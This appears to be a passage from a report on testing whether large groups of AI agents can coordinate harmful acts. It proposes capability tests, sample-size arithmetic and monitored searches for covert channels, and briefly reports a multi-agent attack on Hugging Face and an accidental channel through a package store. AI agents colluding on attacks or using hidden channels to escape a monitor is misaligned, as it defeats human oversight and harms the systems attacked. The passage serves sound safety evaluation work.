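Poor results on a cooperation test are reassuring only if agents capable of coordinating would probably pass it. The test would therefore have to use a developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, since an internal model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It would also need hundreds of agents, days of running time and a way for the agents to keep shared records, because a test with four agents and 20 rounds can't rule out what 1,200 agents might do in a week.

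Researchers would also have to give the agents a real reason to cooperate. They could try bonuses, contracts, a lead agent and several prompts, and judge the model by its best result. In a sealed copy of a computer network, they could give the same group two equally difficult tasks, one harmless and one a simulated attack. If the agents completed only the harmless task, that would suggest they were unwilling to carry out the attack, which training or a clever prompt might change. It would be much better evidence that they were unable to if they failed at both tasks despite serious help.

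The method that Yadav and colleagues used in the company game could narrow down why a group of agents fails. If the group succeeds once a program takes over one part of the cooperation, such as answering requests, then that part alone was holding the agents back, and an attacker might be able to automate it too.

The number of runs matters as well. If the true chance of success is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit on $p$:

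$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If agents never succeed in 60 runs, their true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a success. GovSim used five runs per scenario, and no successes in five runs is still compatible with a rate of about 45%.

Rare successes matter because developers run so many agents. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Attempts by copies of one model won't be fully independent, so researchers should vary the prompts, tools and histories instead of repeating one set-up thousands of times.

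The claim that limited opportunity makes coordinated harm less likely needs its own test, in which agents search for accidental channels like the package store at OpenAI while a monitor examines the whole group's activity. Developers would need to repeat both kinds of test for each new model, since small changes in training have removed or introduced whole patterns of behaviour.
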